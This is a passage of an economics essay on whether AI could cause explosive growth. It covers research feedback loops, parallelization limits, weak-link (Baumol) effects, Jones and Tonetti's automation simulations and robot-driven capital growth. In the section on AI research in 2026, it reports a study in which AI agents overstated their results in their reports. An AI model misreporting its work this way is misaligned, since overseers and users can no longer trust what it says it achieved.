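Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.7 percent and chip research by 0.4 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.7 percent and software research by 0.4 percent. Neither technology would pass the test alone, since 0.7 is less than 1. But when both improve by 1 percent, the pace of each rises by 1.1 percent (the dominant eigenvalue is 1.1), and progress accelerates. So a sceptic cannot rule out acceleration by showing only that each loop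 is too weak on its own.

In one simulation, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues fully automate software research, automate 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and get a singularity within six years. The six years exclude the time needed to automate software research, which they assume has already happened. They base the strength of the feedback on recent trends in AI progress, which would have to hold far beyond the range observed so far. The economic part of the feedback loop also requires rising output to lead to more research. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation of tasks advances fast enough, but how fast it will advance is uncertain. However, automating 5 percent of work outside software is a cautious assumption compared with what the thought experiment assumes.

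Another objection is that the basic equation assumes enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each chip on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough for software progress to become self-reinforcing. If only efficiency improves, research is still slowed by the tasks that people have to do. If AI can do more tasks but is no more efficient, the same computing power is spread over more work.

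Tadepalli estimates a ratio like r for capability progress and another for efficiency progress. The capability estimate is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, while the efficiency estimate is 1.07, only just above it. Both ranges of uncertainty extend below 1. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove almost half of the uncertainty about the outcome.

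The capability condition matters less if AI systems are already more capable than every human, but efficiency still determines how many more of them the same chips could run a year later.

### Experiments, chips and coordination

Research often has steps that have to happen in order. A researcher who needs the result of one experiment to design the next cannot run both at once. Computer scientists use a simple formula, known as Amdahl's law, for the resulting limit. If a share s of a project's time goes on steps that cannot run in parallel and N workers split the rest perfectly, the project speeds up by a factor of:

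1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If one tenth of the work on a project must be done in sequence, even an unlimited number of workers can only make the project ten times as fast. Amodei's estimate of a tenfold speed-up in biology would correspond to about this share, although he did not derive it this way. Digital minds could reduce the share by using faster chips or simulations that replace slow tests, but adding more minds does not shorten the sequential steps.

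Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, built this kind of limit into growth theory in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He asks the reader to imagine a factory where robots build robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. In standard models, by contrast, a large enough R produces any pace of discovery, even with λ below 1.

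Trammell instead puts a ceiling on how much research effort people can use at one time. The ceiling depends on "parallelization technology", his term for whatever helps to divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. Software that organises teams of AI agents is one example. Useful effort is the smaller of the effort available and the ceiling. If the ceiling in the earlier example were 50 times today's effort, the other 950 would be wasted. With λ at 1, the stock of ideas after ten years would be 2.5 times its starting size instead of 6.7.

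What happens in the long run depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, it never gets in the way and the standard results hold.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

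An r above 1 is therefore no longer enough to predict an explosion. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited research before difficulty coordinating them did, so past data are of little use for estimating the ceiling. With unlimited digital minds, coordination would become the limit first, which makes the ceiling especially important in the thought experiment.

Trammell expects automation to speed up innovation greatly, and he does not claim that the ceiling will prevent an explosion. He thinks machines may be much easier to coordinate than people. Copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Switching from human to machine researchers could therefore cause a large one-time rise in the ceiling. His argument also concerns the number of researchers, and digital minds could speed up research in other ways, such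 as by choosing better experiments.

He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. This would help estimate both λ and the ceiling.

Computing power is a more immediate limit on AI research. AI companies test many ideas on smaller models before they train a large one, and those tests use most of their chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Trammell and six others, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Nearly all the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

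Adding many digital minds would still help if researchers could make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments. Otherwise, the limited capacity to run experiments would hold back progress. Cunningham and colleagues discuss only one attempt to measure whether researchers can compensate for scarce chips in this way, and it was inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

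Digital minds also run on chips, so a company short of chips has to choose between more researchers and more experiments. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model, so he does not account for this bottleneck in his 49 percent figure. The stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but how long that can continue depends more on factories and power supplies than on research.

Progress can also come in short bursts. Suppose the computing a model needs is the sum of two parts and AI learns to shrink only one. Once that part is tiny, shrinking it further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which would look like the start of an explosion while it lasted. Some parts also have little room to improve, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

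### AI's effect on AI research in 2026

AI research is the best place to look for early signs of automated discovery, because its experiments are quick and its tools are improving fastest. The measurements so far are mixed.

AI was still weak at fully independent research in mid-2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI learns from its own previous mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computer time. The best agent achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and the agents overstated their results in their reports.

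AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on unpublished research questions. The agents handled the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

Three projects are a small sample, and the models were much less capable than the digital minds in the thought experiment. Their failures are better evidence about when such minds will arrive than about what they could do. But they do show that a model's success on tasks with a clear score is poor evidence that it can choose a promising research question.

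People who work with AI have sped up much more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Its main estimate, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

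METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8.

The estimate is sensitive to method. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

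A new method can speed up AI progress for a while without AI improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI improving itself played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure as they improve.

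If the figure of about two is right, it supports both sides. Doubling the pace of a whole research programme within a year or so is a large effect, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year. But the speedup looks much less than proportional to the increase in effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that the amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. These two numbers can't be used to calculate λ, because lines of code are a poor measure of research effort and experiments did not necessarily become eight times as plentiful. Still, they are consistent with some parts of research speeding up far more than others.

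Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, drew a stronger conclusion from METR's findings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human help, less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The extrapolation holds only if each improvement in AI raises research productivity enough to make the next one possible, and a company can double its pace without reaching that point.

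Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI research is to that point, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also combines many benchmarks. They calculate that AI software becomes about three times as efficient each year, which adds roughly 7 points to the index. Research effort has also had to triple each year to produce that progress. For the process to sustain itself with no additional people or chips, those 7 points would have to triple research productivity, or raise it by about 15 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported productivity gains that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a year's progress less than doubles research productivity.

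The calculation is rough because engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them, and because the 15 percent threshold depends on uncertain estimates of how fast software and research effort have grown. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months. If that means research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, the threshold rises unless software is also improving faster. But Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the gain per point is increasing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

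If AI software crossed the threshold, it could improve at an accelerating rate without more people or chips, but medicine and materials science might not accelerate equally. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve AI software, from broad ones, which raise output in the wider economy. A model could become far better at making code run faster, where a computer can score each attempt immediately, while getting only slightly better at developing a battery that lasts twenty years.

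## Essential tasks that machines do not speed up

In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while industries that improve slowly, including many services, take up a growing share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In 2019 Aghion, Jones and Jones applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They suggested that growth may be limited by work that is "essential and yet hard to improve", however good people get at everything else.

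The earlier example of design and building shows how the disease works. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal amounts of both tasks, buyers spend half their money on each. After digital minds increase design tenfold, it is so cheap that it takes only 9 percent of spending, and after a hundredfold increase it takes 1 percent. A small improvement in a task raises output by roughly the size of the improvement times the task's share of spending, so 10 percent more design adds about 5 percent to output at the start but only 0.1 percent after the hundredfold increase.

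Computers seem to have followed this pattern. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Jones argues that cheap computing did not make people millions of times more productive because a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion (a laborious operation on a table of numbers) almost instantly.

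Weak links also occur within a single job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the many things they do besides reading scans. When a machine takes over three quarters of a job, the worker can spend more time on the quarter that is still scarce, and pay can rise. Jones expects pay to fall where AI takes over the whole job, as may happen to Uber drivers.

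If tasks could replace each other more easily, past automation should have sped up growth. Aghion and colleagues show this with a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which the elasticity is exactly 1. Growth in output per worker is then g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology and α is the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance. A rise in α from one third to two thirds would double both the growth rate and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Machines took over many tasks during the twentieth century, but growth and capital's share of income stayed roughly constant.

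The constancy of capital's share of income is easier to explain if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. Automation raises that share, but the falling price of what machines produce lowers it, and the two effects can cancel out. Aghion and colleagues find that growth can then stay steady even when machines do almost all tasks. They add that the same mechanism can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research, if some essential part of research cannot be automated.

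### The gain from perfect machines

Jones and Tonetti calculate how much richer people would be if machines became infinitely productive at some group of tasks and nothing else changed. Let X be the output of those tasks, R the output of all the others, and s the share of total costs that X accounts for today. Total output Y follows the same kind of formula as in the design-and-building example:

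Y^ρ = X^ρ + R^ρ, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In a competitive market, each group's share of costs equals its share of the right-hand side. For the tasks that machines do not improve, this means:

1 − s = (R/Y)^ρ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks to zero as X becomes infinite. The new level of output is then simply R. Solving the second equation for R/Y gives the gain:

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

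Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, an infinite amount of it would raise output by 2 percent, and with an elasticity of 0.3, by less than 1 percent. Jones and Tonetti also estimate the effect for cognitive work as a whole. Workers receive two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for tasks someone could do remotely on a computer, so these tasks account for one third of GDP. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive AI at all of these tasks would raise output by 19 percent (their March 2026 draft gives 18), about as much as nine years of ordinary growth.

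The table applies the formula to several elasticities. Each entry is output as a multiple of today's.

| Elasticity | Software (2% of costs) | Cognitive labour (one third) | Half of all costs | 95% of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8 | 8,000 |

At an elasticity of 1, every entry would be infinite. Conversable Economist (2026) also gives the 19 percent figure, but as the gain from replacing half of all inputs, which matches an elasticity of 0.2.

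### What the formula holds fixed

The gain from cognitive AI is small partly because the calculation holds everything else fixed. For example, an accountant replaced by AI does no other work. The figures in the next two paragraphs follow from the same production function, but Jones and Tonetti do not report them.

Suppose that all the workers and machines AI frees could do the remaining tasks as well as those already doing them. Those tasks would then have 1/(1 − s) times as many inputs, which multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − s). The exponent in the formula rises from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ), and the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 rises from 19 percent to about 78 percent. Jones and Tonetti derive the larger exponent in an appendix, for labour that moves onto fewer tasks.

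The 78 percent figure is too high because accountants make poor electricians and cannot replace machines such as cranes, but it also misses the gains from adding more machines. If former office workers could do manual jobs as well as manual workers, but could not replace machines, output would at first rise by 48 percent. Once firms had bought enough equipment to restore the old ratio of capital to output, the gain would be about 170 percent. Retraining half the workforce would take years, and many people would never be good at their new jobs, so the true figure is probably well below 170 percent. Still, 19 percent is close to the least that free cognitive work could add at this elasticity.

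Weak links could still allow a decade of very fast growth. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which machines become infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks and never take over the rest. If those tasks make up 95 percent of costs, output rises 3.6-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, even if none of the resources that AI frees move to other work. They do not say how long this would take. If it took ten years, growth would average nearly 14 percent a year. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would average 35 percent, which is above the usual threshold for explosive growth.

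Growth would then fall back, eventually to the rate at which people get better at the last 5 percent of tasks. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, the slides for a January talk, Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the same distinction for cognitive work. They note that a 50 percent gain within a decade would add around 5 points a year to growth (nearer 4 with compounding), but would be only a one-time increase in the level of output. Growth would still be about three times its usual rate for those ten years.

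### How well economists know the elasticity

Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.75 raises the gain from cognitive AI from 19 percent to more than 200 percent, but nobody has measured this elasticity directly. Economists have mostly estimated the elasticity between capital and labour instead. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of that literature by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, who favour a value of 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval and of 0.4 to 0.5 by Alwyn Young.

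Jones and Tonetti treat the published estimates as upper limits on σ. When wages rise, firms spend less on tasks that need people and also hand some of those tasks to machines. The estimates include both responses, but σ measures only the shift between tasks. This reasoning is sound, but Jones and Tonetti also describe the estimates as almost always below 1, while Korinek and colleagues, including Jones, acknowledge estimates both above and below 1.

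Jones and Tonetti also cite computers' falling share of income, which suggests an elasticity below 1 but gives little indication of how far below. Suppose, for illustration, that computing power per unit of output has risen a hundredfold since 2000 and that computers still do the same tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, their share of income would have fallen almost to zero. A fall from 4.3 to 3.0 percent would instead imply an elasticity of about 0.93. But computers have taken on many new tasks since 2000, which raises their share, so the figures could be consistent with a much lower elasticity. Estimating how much lower would require knowing how many tasks they took on.

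The elasticity estimates may also not extrapolate well, because they come from ordinary changes in wages and prices, and no economy has ever seen a third of its work become free. Given time, firms might redesign whole products around cheap AI. A builder could switch to factory-made parts that need almost no skill to fit. But the easy substitutions might just as well run out, so that the elasticity falls as AI becomes more abundant. Using one constant elasticity for every task and every price is a simplification, and it becomes less reliable the further a calculation goes from past experience.

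### Measuring a century of automation

Jones and Tonetti needed a history of automation to estimate how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks, which the static formula does not show. No statistical agency counts automated tasks, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each industry, it listed 100 or more tasks that were essential in the past and still are, and that people could in principle do. In car making, these include assembling engines, fitting windscreens and managing the factory. The tool then estimated what fraction of each task machines did in each decade, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the estimates.

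By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They took over around 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The rate was 1.6 percent in retail and 4.2 percent in computer manufacturing.

With this history, Jones and Tonetti can divide past productivity growth between people and machines. They infer from national statistics that the productivity of labour, as their model defines it, rose by 2.3 percent a year. But as machines take over tasks, the same workers concentrate on fewer of them, and at an elasticity of 0.3 this alone raises labour productivity by about 2.4 percent a year (1.7 divided by 0.7). Almost none of the growth therefore came from people getting better at their tasks. Given TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

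The authors find slow human improvement plausible. They ask how much better a college graduate today would be at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate of 1950, if neither could use a computer. (Not much, they think, except perhaps because of better nutrition.)

They also estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken on another task, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Improving machines at tasks they already do soon stops helping, so growth has come from extending machines to new tasks. This supports sceptics' doubts about AI that excels at only a few things, but it gives much less support to doubts about AI that can learn most things, because such AI could keep taking on new tasks.

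Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and it deserves some suspicion. A language model can produce a confident-sounding percentage for how much of a task machines did in 1957 whether or not good records exist. The printed instructions for the car industry refer to "the fraction of farms" that have automated each task, evidently a leftover from the version for agriculture. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times to measure how much the answers vary.

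If automation in private business was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the software industry it would become negative, which is hard to believe and may suggest that the original estimate is closer to the truth. Changing the elasticity affects the result less, with values between 0.1 and 0.5 giving an advantage in private business of 2.2 to 6.2 points.

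### Simulating the next decades

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function in which each discovery makes the next one harder. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output. They assume that people get better at their own tasks by only 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by "introspection". They run this loop at two speeds.

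In one calibration, AI continues the automation of the past 70 years, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth of income per person rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 percent richer than on the old trend. In the other calibration, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, or 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and reaches nearly 10 percent in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks need people forever.

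Tasks that machines never take over make little difference at first. In their slow calibration, Jones and Tonetti compare an economy where people always keep 3 percent of tasks with one where machines eventually do everything. In the long run, growth settles at 0.5 percent a year in the first and explodes in the second, but the two follow nearly identical paths for about 75 years. Arguments about the 2030s or 2040s therefore depend little on whether people will always do jobs such as kindergarten teaching or professional sport.

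How strong the loop is comes down to one number, which Jones and Tonetti write as Φ. It is the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when total output, and with it research spending, rises by 1 percent. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. A rough version for checking against data is:

Φ ≈ (growth in people's own productivity + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

Φ is about 1 with an automation rate of 1.7 percent and about 2 with the computer industry's rate of 4 percent. So doubling the pace of automation roughly doubles the strength of the feedback. Weak links still slow the explosion. A simple equation with the same Φ and the same starting growth as the computer calibration would reach infinity after 23 years, while the full simulation takes about 40.

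Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary, and its numbers have changed with each version. The January slides used an elasticity of 0.5 and had no fast calibration. In a talk in May, Jones showed a faster version of the fast path, which he called "Moore's Law Everywhere". Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, reports an elasticity of 0.2 in a later draft with the same 13 percent growth in 2040.

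| Version (2026) | Elasticity | Slow path: income above old trend in 2040 | Slow path: income above old trend in 2060 | Fast path: growth around 2030 | Fast path: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.5 | 4% | 19% | not simulated | not simulated |
| March | 0.3 | 3% | 13% | 6% | nearly 10% |
| May and later | 0.2 | 4% | 15% | 7% | 13% |

The slow path hardly changed even though the elasticity more than halved, but its distant future changed completely. In January Φ was 1.40, so growth eventually exploded in the central case. Jones and Tonetti expected at the time that weak links would delay the explosion by about 75 years, according to Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future*, a summary of a February talk. In March Φ was 0.95, and growth in the same case levelled off, though at a remarkable 19 percent a year. A result that changes so much between drafts is a poor guide to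 the twenty-second century. The fast path sped up even though a lower elasticity alone should slow it, so other inputs presumably changed too.

Both paths start in 2020. In the fast one, machines throughout the economy begin to improve at the computer industry's pace that year, and growth is already above 4 percent. A later start would push back all the dates on the fast path.

Neither path simulates a world with unlimited digital minds. On the slow path, where automation continues at its historical pace, people would still do about 14 percent of all tasks in 2040, down from 19 percent in 2023, whereas in the thought experiment AI takes over every purely cognitive task almost at once. The slow path is a forecast for an economy where such minds arrive late or spread slowly, so it offers little support for the view that growth would stay at 2 percent even with them. The fast path comes closer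 to the thought experiment. Jones and Tonetti present it as an example of weak links limiting growth, but growth on that path still reaches double digits within about 20 years of its start.

Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. But he expects a delay, because he thinks growth cannot take off until the vast majority of weak links are removed. He cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race showed that they could work.

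### Objections to the weak-link forecasts

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) accepts the paper as an account of past automation but doubts it will change any AI optimist's mind. He points out that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago.

One of his complaints is that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern. In practice, companies would aim their research at whatever was limiting production. Baumol's cost disease strengthens this argument, because a bottleneck takes a growing share of spending, so the reward for removing it grows too. But health care and teaching have been expensive for decades, and progress has been slow even though many people have tried to make them more productive. Digital minds would make such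 attempts far cheaper, which would help most where good ideas are scarce and least where patients or parents want a person.

The single stock of ideas also means that better AI cannot specifically speed up the development of better AI. Davidson and colleagues use a model with separate sectors, which reaches a singularity within six years. They assume that automation follows recent trends in AI, whereas Jones and Tonetti infer its pace from decades in which machines took over tasks one at a time. This difference seems to explain most of the gap between six years and several decades.

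Coey also wants the model to include digital workers, a stock of labour that grows with investment in AI instead of with population. Formally, the model already includes them, because machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task and a digital worker is a machine that is good at the task. But the model does not include a machine that becomes good at thousands of tasks in the same year. In its equations, machines overtake people at tasks in a fixed order, fitted to data since 1950, and a general-purpose worker would break that order.

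Coey raises another problem with perfect substitution, which is that a better machine in the model either replaces a person at a task or does nothing for that task. Many people instead use AI to get better at work they still do. An electrician with an AI assistant might rewire a house in half the time. In an economy where people keep some tasks forever, long-run growth equals the rate at which people improve at those tasks. If AI tools raised that rate from 0.5 to 3 percent a year, long-run growth would also rise to 3 percent. The comparison with the graduate of 1950 does not address this objection, because it excludes the tools.

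Finally, Coey doubts that past data can determine the parameters. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, or choose better experiments, and either would change the idea production function. He doesn't estimate by how much, and he admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them. Jones and Tonetti tried one structural change, letting people invent new goods that need new tasks. They report that it made the model much more complicated but left many of its predictions the same.

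In Bayesian Investor, McCluskey attributes the disagreement almost entirely to robots. He expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because he thinks machines will match a typical worker at general physical labour around the end of this decade. The slow path, as he reads it, delays this until the 2040s or later. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when learning one task began to help a system with others, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 are too old to show the effect.

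Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that they expect people to keep doing for at least several decades, including calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate deal. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. He thinks their model would produce his forecast if it used his assumptions, and the 95 percent calculation suggests that he may be right, at least for some years. His timetable for robots is a bold guess, supported mainly by progress on cognitive benchmarks and a few demonstrations of dexterity.

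McCluskey also says that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This goes too far, because a shortage of electricity would also be a weak link, and the elasticity would still determine how much it reduces output. He does expect such weak links after 2030, and mentions limits on energy. An important difference from human labour is that robots can build power stations and mines much faster than people can raise and train more people.

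## Energy, materials and machines that build machines

Most of the work that digital minds cannot do by themselves is physical, so the dispute about weak links soon becomes one about robots, factories and power stations. Fukuyama points out that Google and Meta could grow so quickly because software is easy to copy, whereas firms that make physical objects run into diminishing returns much sooner. He thinks people in Silicon Valley wrongly expect the rest of the economy to behave like software. A machine without hands can design a better mousetrap but cannot build it or test prototypes. He also says that at 10 percent growth a year, China, America and Europe would soon run out of farmland, water, energy and almost everything else.

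Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, turns the point about hands into a growth model. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines need far more computation for things people find easy, such as picking up a cup, than for things people find hard, such as algebra. The economist Pascual Restrepo had modelled an economy in which computers eventually do all essential work and workers' share of income falls to zero. Bara adds an essential physical task that computers cannot do at any price. Output is then:

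Y = (Q/c)^(1−β) × (B × L)^β

Q is computing power, c is the computing needed to replace one unit of human thinking, L is human labour, B is how productive people are at physical work, and β is the importance of that work. Human labour stays scarce, and workers keep a share β of all income.

Output still grows by more than 10 percent a year in Bara's numerical example, where β is one half and computing power grows by about 22 percent a year, even if the number of workers and their skills never increase. So the task that nobody can automate protects wages much better than it limits growth. This result depends on an elasticity of 1 between thinking and physical work. With a lower elasticity, output would approach a ceiling.

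Bara also considers a case in which computers can do physical work but need ten million times as much computing per hour for it as for thinking. Computers then take over the thinking after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. If computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as the stock of AI chips has recently done, they would take over the physical work after about 15 years. The assumption that machines can never do a certain task is harder to defend, because human brains control human hands on 20 watts.

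### When factories can make workers

In today's economy, each extra machine adds less output unless there are extra people to use it. A building firm with ten workers gains a great deal from its first digger and almost nothing from its thirtieth. If robots could do physical work as well as people, the firm could buy a robot to drive each new digger. Diminishing returns to capital would disappear because factories could make workers as well as machines. Doubling the number of mines, power stations, factories and robots would then double the output of everything, including the production of more of them.

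Economists write this as:

Y = AK

K is the stock of capital, which now includes the robots and computers that do the work. A is the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe it as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If people invest a share s of output and a share d of the capital wears out each year, capital changes by sAK − dK, and both capital and output grow at the rate:

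g = sA − d

Suppose that A is 0.4, people invest 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 3 percent, which is not explosive. If A is 1 and people invest half of output, growth is 45 percent. The table gives other combinations, all with d at 5 percent.

| Output per unit of capital (A) | 20% invested | 50% invested | 80% invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3% | 15% | 27% |
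| 0.7 | 9% | 30% | 51% |
| 1 | 15% | 45% | 75% |
| 2 | 35% | 95% | 155% |

Under full automation, growth could therefore be either ordinary or explosive, depending on how fast machines repay their cost and how much of their output people reinvest.

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production, even without automating research, would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, unless people save very little or machines are very slow to replicate. If technology also improves, growth accelerates. For example, the number of robots might double in one year and triple in the next.

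For capital to grow rapidly, robots would only need to be able to make capital goods, not replace people everywhere. Suppose consumer services still need people, the elasticity of substitution between people and capital in those services is 1, and capital accounts for a third of their cost. If capital grew by 45 percent a year, consumption would grow by about 15 percent a year. With a lower elasticity, the shortage of people would hold consumption back even as the number of factories grew rapidly.

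Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, identify three drivers of very fast growth:

- AI workers restore increasing returns. Twice as many workers and machines produce twice as much with existing ideas, and the larger economy also finds more new ideas.
- The AI workforce can expand quickly because computing is cheap compared with wages.
- Automating most tasks within a few years produces a large level effect, even if people keep some tasks.

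The second driver needs no new technology, but it depends on costs. In their model, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output invested. They estimate that the computing for each worker costs about $15,000, so investing 20 percent of output would be enough, but this leaves out the robot's body. Adding one of the industrial robots they mention, at around $100,000 each, to every AI worker would raise the required investment to 83 percent of output. If each robot did the work of three people, it would be about 45 percent, which is very high but not absurd. With a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, also within the range they cite, the computing alone would cost $150,000 at the prices they used, although those prices have been falling.

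Erdil and Besiroglu complain that arguments from physical limits rarely include numbers. Everyone agrees that growth must stop eventually, so the useful question is how much growth the limits allow before then. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

### How quickly machines repay their cost

Optimists often use wages to estimate how quickly a machine would pay for itself. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman notes that an advanced AI chip cost about $30,000, which a professional paid $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), the physicist Damon Binder, now at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes a similar calculation for physical work. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

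These calculations explain why the first investors would invest quickly, but they don't reliably predict how fast a machine economy could grow. As robots became plentiful, the wages they saved would fall and each new robot would take longer to repay its price. The economy as a whole also has to use steel, electricity and factory time to build the machines.

The ratio of output to capital is a safer guide. US output is about $29 trillion a year, and Erdil and Besiroglu value US capital at $70 trillion, so A is near 0.4. American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value in 2022 for each dollar of physical capital, according to data in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. With A at 0.48, even an economy that reinvested all its output would grow by only 43 percent a year.

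Forethought nevertheless estimates that the number of robots could at first double in about a year. That would require roughly twice as much output from the same equipment. Forethought argues that automated factories could achieve this by running day and night under much better management, but chip plants and steel mills already run day and night.

China's boom is a useful comparison because hundreds of millions of people moved from farms to factories, giving Chinese industry something close to an expandable workforce for several decades. It could also copy foreign technology. Erdil and Besiroglu cite sustained growth of around 10 percent a year, with a peak near 15 percent. The AK formula gives 11 percent if A is 0.4 and people invest 40 percent of output, a share that some East Asian countries have reached. Even with a larger supply of workers, growth would reach 30 percent only if machines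 repaid their cost faster or people reinvested far more.

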